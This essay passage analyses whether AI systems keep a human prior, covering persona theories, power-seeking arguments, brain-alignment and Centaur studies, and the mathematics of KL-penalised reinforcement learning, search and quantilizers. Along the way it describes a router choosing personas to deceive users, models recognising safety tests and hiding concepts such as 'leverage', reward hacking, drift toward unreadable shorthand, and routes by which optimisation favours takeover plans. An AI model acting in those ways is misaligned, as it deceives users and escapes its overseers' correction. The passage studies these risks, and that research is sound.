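Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, on which the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves them. At the other extreme is the operating-system view, on which the network has no goals and merely runs the simulation. If the operating-system view is right, making the Assistant's intentions safe is enough to make the system's intentions safe.

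Networks can acquire goal-directed behaviour without simulating human characters. For example, networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. The dispute is over whether post-training adds this kind of behaviour to a network that can already simulate people.

In one test, Marks and colleagues wrote the user's side of a conversation in which the user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads means calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means working out how to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the text just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task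 Claude prefers. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

Post-training had changed more than what the Assistant says, since the line belonged to the user and a coin has no personality. This rules out the strictest operating-system view, in which the network remains a pure predictor, but it doesn't establish that the network is a shoggoth. Traits of the Assistant may leak into everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. There is also evidence against a shoggoth. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model would. A shoggoth with its own plans would presumably have used the opportunity, although a patient one might not have.

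An intermediate possibility is that a network switches between human-like characters in a way that makes the whole system deceptive, which is a problem for the human-prior view. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know and Alice is never asked, so the system deceives its users even though neither character is dishonest.

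Marks and colleagues call the mechanism that switches between personas a router. A router trained to keep users engaged could try personas until one held the user's attention. The personas would come from the human prior, but the router would select them by whether they succeeded, just as sampled plans are selected. Every sentence might sound human while the overall pattern served a goal that none of the personas has. Marks and colleagues expect such routers to be simple and their goals to be predictable from the training. In reply to a commenter, one of them agreed that there could be a whole range between a simple router and a shoggoth.

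Other commenters thought the post overstated how human the systems are. One argued that any system selected for conversing usefully in human language was bound to show some human-like behaviour. This commenter would bet that a model trained on an alien civilisation's text would be more like our language models than our models are like us. Both models, the commenter said, would write a whole file of code in one pass without tiring, and would start each session with no memory of the last except written notes. Another commenter answered that a model trained only on Klingon text couldn't predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma, whereas a model trained on English can, and a developer can connect that prediction to real actions.

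The two commenters are comparing different things. The alien model and ours would be alike in stamina and memory, which affect how a system works. The second commenter's comparison is more relevant to whether a plan leaves people alive and in charge. But it only concerns what a system can predict, and no one benefits unless the system uses those predictions to choose its actions.

Another objection is that heavier training for long tasks might distort the Assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the training text. Marks and colleagues also consider this possible, but they did not find the theory less useful in 2025, when companies considerably expanded post-training.

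### Power-seeking and the means a character would use

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the idea of personas to challenge a familiar argument for catastrophe, that powerful AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He objects to treating a vague argument about incentives as proof. One of its hidden assumptions, he writes, is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it purely by calculating consequences. If post-training selects a human-like character, that character has its own ways of doing things. A conscientious researcher who wants to cure a disease doesn't derive every step from that aim and never considers seizing a rival's laboratory.

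Amodei disagrees that disaster follows from an AI having goals at all, but he still thinks a model could take up power-seeking as part of a persona or imitate the AI rebellions in science fiction. He regards the combination of intelligence, agency and poor controllability as a recipe for existential danger.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called this a straw man in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals is irrelevant. Writers describe a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to follow, but one that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would cause the same trouble. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and that an agent doesn't have to calculate consequences to seek power, because one guided by virtues could also conclude that it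 would be good to become more powerful.

Yudkowsky's reply addresses the word "single" but not the other half of Amodei's objection. A system that adds up the value of paperclips, staples and clocks and takes the highest-scoring action is still a maximiser, like Turner's pure maximiser. Amodei's point is that a system could refuse some means however well they score, as Turner's safe chooser does. Training on human characters could produce such refusals.

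Mowshowitz accepts that current models are best understood as psychologically complex, but he thinks the complexity is a way of coping with their limitations. As those limitations disappear, he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and act optimally, as he says people do when they become very good at something.

That comparison supports him only in part. A chess grandmaster has lost most of an amateur's quirks and plays much closer to the best possible moves. But grandmasters don't usually drug their opponents, though it would improve their results, and getting better at chess doesn't make them more likely to. They have lost the habits that led to defeats but mostly kept their scruples. However, arbiters and the risk of disgrace also help to deter cheating, and an AI system far more capable than its overseers might have little to fear from either.

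## How human-like current models are when measured

In the 2023 thread, dxu wanted Cannell to show that the concepts inside language models have counterparts in human thought, and thought that most of the papers Cannell had cited either didn't claim this or didn't justify it.

Researchers have since used brain scans, similarity tests and gambling games to compare models with people. The results depend a good deal on how strictly researchers score the match.

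### Predicting brain activity from a model

Cannell's specific claim was that language models arrive at the same internal representations as the parts of the cortex that handle language. The usual test gives a person and a model the same text and asks how well the model's internal activity predicts the person's brain activity. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) follows a typical procedure with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers take the activity of one layer of the model, smear it out in time to imitate the slow response of blood flow, and fit a weighted sum of it to the signal in each voxel. They fit the weights on eight scanning runs, test them on a ninth, and then rotate the runs. The score for voxel v is

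score(v) = max over layers ℓ of corr(X_ℓ w_ℓ, y_v)

where X_ℓ is the activity of layer ℓ, w_ℓ contains the fitted weights and y_v is the recorded signal. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. To estimate the ceiling, *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025) uses one group of people's brain activity to predict another group's.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers used a GPT-based model to pick sentences that should increase or decrease activity in the language network, a set of brain regions that respond selectively to language. The model's predictions were accurate enough that the sentences had the intended effects in new participants. The response depended most on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was.

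But a weighted sum can link systems that work differently. Suppose one system does clock arithmetic with twelve units, one for each hour, and adds by stepping from unit to unit. Another stores each hour as a point on a circle and adds by rotating the point. Each of the point's coordinates is a weighted sum of the twelve units' activity, so the first system's activity predicts the second's perfectly, and the score is 1.

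Shallow features of the text can also raise the score. If brain activity and model activity both jump at the start of every sentence, each will help to predict the other. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required the model's activity to predict brain activity better than controls did. These included random features with the same number of dimensions, and the model's own activity shifted in time so that it no longer lined up with the text. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. Repeated recordings in one of the datasets predicted each other's patterns well, so the procedure can detect a real match. However, even before the controls were applied, only 35 of 414 predictive comparisons showed a positive correlation, so the model features may have been poor. Jia doesn't claim that the result applies to language models in general.

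There is also evidence that a model's match to brain activity helps it perform well. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting text. These models did substantially worse than matched brain-aligned models on over 200 tasks that included syntax, meaning and reasoning. So models seem to need some of the information that shows up in brain recordings, though they could still process it in their own way.

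The more serious limitation for the debate is that the models match the brain's language network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) distinguishes formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which is using language to achieve goals in the world. Functional abilities may draw on non-linguistic thinking, and using them doesn't engage the language network. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a model's match with the brain follows its formal competence rather than its functional competence. Even if Cannell is entirely right about the linguistic cortex, that would tell us little about planning, which the brain does mostly elsewhere.

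### Maps of concepts

Another way to compare concepts is to ask which things seem alike. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues asked 77 open-weight models about 35,000 questions each, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car (*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, 2025). They used each model's answers to build a 30-dimensional map of 128 objects, with similar objects close together. Other researchers had already built a human map from 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. Studdiford and colleagues rotated, shifted and scaled each model's map to fit the human one, and measured how much of the human map's variation it explained.

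Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, matched people better than base models. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a good match even after Studdiford and colleagues controlled for size and other differences between models. This could mean that assistant training makes models' concepts more human-like, or that base models answer the test questions more erratically because they haven't been trained to answer questions.

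Two of the comparisons make it harder to read the score as a measure of human-like thought. GPT-5.4 matched the human map less well than some open models that do much worse on standard benchmarks. And FastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers and can't reason, did notably well. Evidently, much of what people consider similar can be recovered from which words appear together. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) comes closer to dxu's request, because it calculates similarities from activity inside the model rather than from the model's stated answers. But a match there could also come from which words appear together, so it wouldn't by itself show human-like thought.

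Huh and colleagues (2024) made the bolder claim that all capable networks are converging on the same representation. They proposed this Platonic Representation Hypothesis after finding that vision and language models became more alike as they improved. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in the measurements. Wider networks score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of items between the two models, recomputed the best score many times, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores.

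Most of the convergence in the overall shape of the maps then disappeared. Agreement about neighbours remained. The measure here is the average overlap between each item's k nearest neighbours in the two models:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where N_X(i) is the set of item i's nearest neighbours in model X, and the sum runs over all n items. If two models share five of the ten nearest neighbours of "violin", that item contributes 0.5. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items.

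*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that the agreement isn't only local. The paper joins all the items in each map into a single tree with the shortest possible total link length, and finds that different models' trees increasingly share the same links. But the convergence weakened as the comparison required closer agreement on the lengths of those links, so models agree about which items are near each other but much less about how near they are.

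This agreement between networks gives some support to Cannell's idea that only a narrow set of efficient solutions exists, but networks could converge on representations that differ from human ones. Some evidence does connect the two. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites studies in which a language model's representation of a caption aligned with brain activity in people looking at the matching picture.

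### A workspace-like structure in Claude

The most ambitious claim that models resemble humans is about how a model organises its thinking. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read from. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that something similar has developed in Claude. They make no claim about whether Claude has experiences.

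Researchers looked for representations that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the network's activity would alter its output at that point and later in the text, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts. Averaging separates a general readiness to mention a concept from what the model is about to say in one context. The method converts the activity at any point into a ranked list of words. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", though neither was in the prompt or the output.

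These representations have other properties of a workspace. The model can call them up on instruction, use them in intermediate steps of reasoning and apply them to different tasks, and they make up only a small part of its activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and made many routine inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning. When told not to think of something, the model sometimes represented it anyway, which resembles a human failure of self-control.

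Gurnee and colleagues also list differences from the brain. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back to the processes that sent them, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. The model has no clearly separate input processors, and it isn't clear that its concepts compete for entry to the workspace as sharply as they do in the brain. The work comes from Anthropic, which invited outside comment. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and their questions partly shaped the final report. They also helped develop the version of the theory that inspired the work, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

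If the finding holds up, it is better evidence than a brain score, because the researchers changed the representations and observed the effects. But it doesn't show that Claude inherited the arrangement from human text. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a format many processes can read is useful to anything that reasons in several steps. A system trained on an alien civilisation's writing might therefore develop one too.

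### Predicting human choices

Cannell also listed cognitive biases among the things language models pick up from people. Famous puzzles are a poor test of this, because a model may have read them in a textbook, along with the usual wrong answers. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, covering about 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and what the participant had done so far, and named the result Centaur.

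Centaur's average loss was 0.44 per choice on participants it had not been trained on, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%. The probability was about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and about 56% for Llama without the fine-tuning. Llama's result is more interesting for the human-prior view because it nearly matched the specialised models with only general training, whereas Centaur had been fine-tuned on this kind of data.

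Llama-like models lack some human tendencies. In the horizon task, people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs, and they try the less familiar option more often when they have many turns left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues note that many language models don't explore this way, but when the researchers let Centaur play by itself, it explored and earned about as much as people did.

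Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, disputed the resemblance, pointing out that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a player pulls the left lever fifty times, then switches to the right one for good when the left stops giving rewards. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only once, but if it played the game itself, it would never switch from the left lever.

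Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In a game where the better lever changed after 50 turns, it predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less, and in some runs it never switched. The use of a simulated learner instead of people slightly weakens the comparison. On the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur picked the better option on each turn, and found neither the effect of a longer horizon nor the improvement over time that people show. This is compatible with Binz and colleagues' result, because two players can earn the same total through different sequences of choices.

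Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text said. Centaur should then have stopped predicting human choices well. Its predictions got worse, but they still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their answers. Its behaviour can be defended as good prediction, because the order was followed by a record of somebody who plainly wasn't obeying it, and a good predictor should go by the record. But this doesn't defend Centaur as a model of a person, who would have obeyed the order or at least been puzzled by it.

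*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur could fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not, and so models behaviour without modelling cognition. A test by Binz and colleagues, based on economic games, partly answers this. Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time, but artificial players with matched statistics only 35% of the time. This shows that the trained model is tuned to people, though the same method might also work for another species if trained on its behaviour.

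### Learning from few examples

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 11 million a year. At three-quarters of a word per token, that person would need about 20,000 years to get through 300 billion tokens, and companies train their best models on much more. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people also have sights, sounds and the chance to ask questions. Still, a learner that needs so much more data probably began with a prior that gave human language less weight, which suggests that untrained networks and infant brains have different inductive biases.

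*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reviews work in which a model's match with the brain's language network peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, then levelled off or declined, though training continued to 300 billion. By the same arithmetic, the peak came after the equivalent of roughly 140 to 550 years of human experience. Studdiford and colleagues, however, found that models with more training data tended to match people's similarity judgements somewhat better.

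A network's bias after pretraining matters more than its bias before any training, because later training and new tasks start from the pretrained network. Pope thought that pretraining on human data would make this bias at least somewhat human. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a small check on that idea. Players sort cards that differ in colour, shape and number of items, and have to work out the rule from being told whether each attempt was right. The rule then changes without warning. People generally do well after a few cards, though they sometimes stick to the old rule or drop one that still works. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, which had no training on this test, made both kinds of error much more often than people do.

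Other failures aren't recognisably human. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways in response to simple changes and absurd instructions, and attributes this to its lack of the most basic limits on human cognition. Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

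All these tests of Centaur concern a model built on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, so they can't establish how the newest systems behave. Un-human mistakes did persist in later models. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, produced reasoning that 3 + 5 is 8 and then contradicted it. A model that stops miscounting letters has become more accurate, but not necessarily more human-like. Greater ability should also remove human-like mistakes, and comparing errors will then provide little evidence for or against either view.

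### From concepts to plans and motives

Brain scores, similarity maps and shared neighbours are evidence about a model's concepts, but systems with the same concepts can still make conflicting plans, as Cannell's AIXIs would.

The gambling tasks come closer to plans, since a series of choices between two levers is a very short plan. In these tasks, Centaur's own play is more relevant than its prediction scores, and its play was less human-like than its predictions. None of these games lets a player win by disabling the other players or the experimenter, which is the sort of option Bensinger's argument is about. Centaur also predicted people's moral decisions in an experiment outside its training data, but that isn't evidence that it would make the same decisions itself.

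Among these studies, only the workspace experiments provide evidence about motives. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" in the workspace when the model's output didn't mention them. They sometimes also found "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. A system can therefore deliberate in human concepts and still behave well partly because it has recognised that it is being tested.

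In another, more encouraging experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations even when no one interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace. When the researchers removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared, so the human concepts were affecting the model's behavior in those situations.

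## Whether reinforcement learning and search keep the human prior

Most of what is human-like in a language model comes from pretraining. Reinforcement learning then favours outputs that score well, whether or not they are human-like. Search does the same, for example when the model writes many answers and developers keep only the best. How much of the human prior survives depends on how strongly developers optimise for a high score. For one common training method, a formula gives the exact relationship.

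### The base model as a prior

Let x be a complete output, such as a written plan, with reward r(x). The base model produces x with probability base(x), and the trained model produces it with probability π(x). Plain reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the ideal solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, however rarely the base model would have written it. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

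To prevent it, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β · Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / base(x)]

The second sum is the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence. The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of what maximises J. Since r(x) equals β · ln exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

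J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / (base(x) · exp(r(x)/β))]

The products base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(x) = base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

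The result has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The odds between two outputs equal their odds in the base model times exp(difference in reward / β).

Suppose the base model is a million times more likely to write an ordinary successful plan than a dangerous one. The ordinary plan earns a reward of 0.5 and the dangerous one earns 1.

| β | Factor in favour of the dangerous plan | Its odds after training |
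|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.1 | 148 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 0.036 | about a million | roughly even |
| 0.02 | 72 billion | 72,000 to 1 in its favour |

The human prior lowers the dangerous plan's odds by a fixed factor, here 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Optimisation raises them by 0.5/β nats. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.02 increases that from 5 to 25 nats, which improves the plan's odds almost 500 million times. The prior therefore protects people only while the optimisation is limited.

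The example assumes that the dangerous plan scores higher. When a plan's outcome depends partly on luck, r(x) is its average score, so a plan that works more often scores higher. In the earlier pair of plans, the takeover plan was 30 bits longer but succeeded 90% of the time, while the other succeeded 1% of the time. If the base model's odds match those lengths, the takeover plan becomes more likely than the other once β falls below about 0.043.

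If a checker instead marks the output itself, giving 1 to every correct proof and 0 to everything else, all correct proofs gain by the same factor. Their relative odds stay the same as in the base model, however small β is. Korbak and colleagues note that discarding unacceptable samples is meant to produce the same kind of distribution. A human-like proof therefore stays more likely than an alien one that is also correct. This supports the human-prior view, but only for tasks where human-like attempts sometimes pass. If none do, as Bensinger expects for fast brain emulation, only alien attempts remain.

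### Penalties and search in practice

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers usually stop earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tracked policies as they trained against a learned reward model, with a separate "gold-standard" reward model standing in for human judges. The gold score rose until the policy reached a certain KL distance from its starting point, then fell. At a given distance, adding a KL penalty raised the score on the learned reward model but did not measurably raise the gold score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen distance, so the distance seems to matter more than how developers enforce it.

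Search can move a system's output just as far from the human prior without changing any weights. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a scorer picks one. The scorer can only pick from those n, so this raises an answer's probability by at most a factor of n. With 100 samples, the one-in-a-million plan has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. With a million samples, it appears at least once about 63% of the time, and if it has the highest score, the scorer picks it whenever it appears. More search therefore weakens the prior, just as lowering β does.

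A small distance isn't always safe either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models that occasionally give an enormous undeserved score. Suppose one useless output, with a base probability of one in a million, scores 1,000 by mistake. A policy that writes it 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 while staying within 0.1 nats of the base model, but its usefulness hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small distance without being any more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, loosening the penalty does make the policy more useful.

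They tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the models overrated. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence, for a negligible gain. Capping the reward removes the danger from enormous scores, but it wouldn't help in the table above, where no score exceeds 1.

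### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the optimisation directly. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Start with a distribution D over actions, for instance one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. Rank the actions by expected utility, keep the best fraction q of the probability, and draw at random from what is left. Apart from an adjustment for an action on the borderline, the probabilities are

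Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for all others

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If every action has some hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) c(a)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the system just imitated people. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% gives the one-in-a-million plan a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and a higher score for that plan can't increase it. Under the KL penalty, by contrast, a large enough advantage in reward overcomes any prior.

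Bensinger's filtered draw is a quantilizer. If every plan either works or fails, and a fraction q of the plans in the starting distribution work, drawing from the ones that work is the same as drawing from the best fraction q. Bensinger started with plans weighted by length, but a quantilizer can start with human plans instead. This limits the harm relative to the human level, but the limit weakens as the task gets harder. The harm is at most ten times the human level if one human-like plan in ten works, but if only one in a billion works, the limit rises to a billion times the human level and offers almost no protection.

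The guarantee also fails in several other situations:

- **Repeated choices.** If a system quantilizes each of ten steps with q at 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely, and a particular ten-step sequence 10 billion times as likely. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.
- **Hidden benefits.** Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that if the unstated part of what people value has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. Someone who occasionally checks for gas leaks gains nothing on the stated goal by doing so. A quantilizer may drop the check altogether, and the inequality above doesn't count that loss.
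- **Delegation.** A system could settle for building a maximiser and letting it do the work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if D treats it as bizarre. But people now hand a great deal of work to AI systems, so a distribution based on their current behaviour might not.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulated games, giving each system human demonstrations and a flawed goal. In one game, the designer wanted a hopping robot to travel but rewarded it for leaning forward. A system trained only on the reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than systems trained only on the reward in all three games. They did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same mathematics, says the method suits tasks where doing a small factor better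 than a human demonstrator is enough. Fast brain emulation probably requires a larger improvement than that.

### Imitations of people in unfamiliar situations

If a person would never take some action, a policy at any finite KL divergence from that person never takes it either. But a base model only imitates people, and it gives the action some small probability, which reinforcement learning can increase.

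A base model might give a probability of one in a million to a plan that people never write. Pretraining does little to correct this error, because it adds only about a millionth of a nat to the loss. A policy that always writes the plan has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base model, but an infinite divergence from the human distribution that the model imitates.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is worst for simple behaviour in new situations. Its theorem is about an ideal imitator, a Solomonoff inductor that has observed human actions. For any program that predicts those actions well, a slightly longer program copies it until something unprecedented happens, and from then on takes whatever actions bring nearly the maximum reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so the data can't rule out the longer one.

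The extra instructions have to describe the reward, the event and a search for high-scoring actions. If they take 100 bits, the longer program has 2^(−100) of the shorter one's weight. After the new event, a reward-maximising agent can therefore behave like the longer program for the rest of its life at a total penalty of about 100 bits, or 69 nats. The instructions don't get longer if the agent lives longer. More human data helps very little, since it excludes only events that have already occurred, and simple new events keep occurring.

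This argument combines the two views of advanced AI. The imitator has a human prior in familiar situations but falls back on weighting programs by length in unfamiliar ones. That weighting favors a short program for getting reward over a long description of human scruples.

Real networks aren't Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and was rewarded when another copy, playing the student, wrote something with positive sentiment. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats over the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either, which the scoring system counted as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, because after a few silent turns more silence was likely under the base model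 too.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, preferred the untrained teacher about 89% of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, the trained teacher was silent less often but still lost about 85% of the comparisons. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves this way. The trained teacher was therefore probably further from real people than from the model that imitates them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a small average divergence per token gives little reassurance.

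The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour that people rarely show. It didn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, and the behaviour it amplified, silence, is rude but not catastrophic. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. The imitator asks a human for help when these probabilities add up to too little. In theory, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow only "decently-superhuman performance".

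### Sharpening old abilities or adding new ones

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to reason in ways it never learned from people. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after training in which a program checks the model's maths answers or runs the code it writes.

They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt on each of two problems, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, which makes the model far more useful, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50% because the model can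 no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, average success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

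Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard questions from one set, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of the questions. A model is also very unlikely to pass a full set of coding tests by luck.

These models stayed close to their base models without a KL penalty, which Yue and colleagues left out when they compared training algorithms. In a separate test, a small penalty made pass@128 much lower without improving single attempts. A likely reason the models stayed close is that the algorithms learn only from answers the model itself writes. Each training step in the comparison used 128 problems with eight answers each, or 1,024 answers. A kind of answer with a one-in-a-million chance on every problem would appear about once in 1,000 steps, and training can't reward it until it appears.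 Once rewarded, it becomes more frequent and earns reward more often.

These results give the human-prior view some support, since the trained models mostly reused reasoning that pretraining had made available. They are less reassuring about dangerous plans, because a plan can be in the base model's distribution without being something a person would typically do. In the table above, sharpening raised the dangerous plan's probability from one in a million to near certainty without adding any new ability.

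*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, in which a model masters easier tasks before harder ones. To see how this could work, suppose a solution needs four unusual steps, and the base model has a 1% chance of taking each. It will write the whole solution about once in 100 million attempts, so ordinary training would practically never find it. If developers first reward the opening step, then the first two steps together, and so on, each stage needs only about 100 attempts to succeed. Each stage only reinforces something the model can already do, but the final model reliably produces a solution that nobody could in practice have gotten from the base model.

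The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow when judging what a base model can already do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce the right answer. They also suggest that continued scaling and interaction with an environment over many turns might let reinforcement learning go beyond the base model's abilities. The models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and companies have since expanded reinforcement learning considerably.

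### Drift from ordinary language

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model writes. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation, storytelling, dialogue and coding in which maximising reward made text less fluent, less varied or more repetitive, and the silent teacher is an extreme case of this effect.

For written reasoning, the formula predicts drift only where wording affects the score. If two ways of phrasing an argument always get the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the base model. But suppose developers penalize length, so that a correct answer in clipped private shorthand scores 0.1 more than one in plain English. At β = 0.02, the odds of shorthand over plain English rise by a factor of 148, so shorthand that began at odds of 1 to 100 becomes the more common of the two. Without a penalty for diverging from the base model, the objective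 has no term that favors a return to ordinary prose.

Yue and colleagues found little sign of such drift in one model with seven billion parameters. They took 16 of its answers to each of two competition problems and measured how predictable the text was to the base model. The answers were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical answers. The sample is small and the model was rewarded only for correct answers, so the result is weak evidence about systems with heavier training or other incentives.

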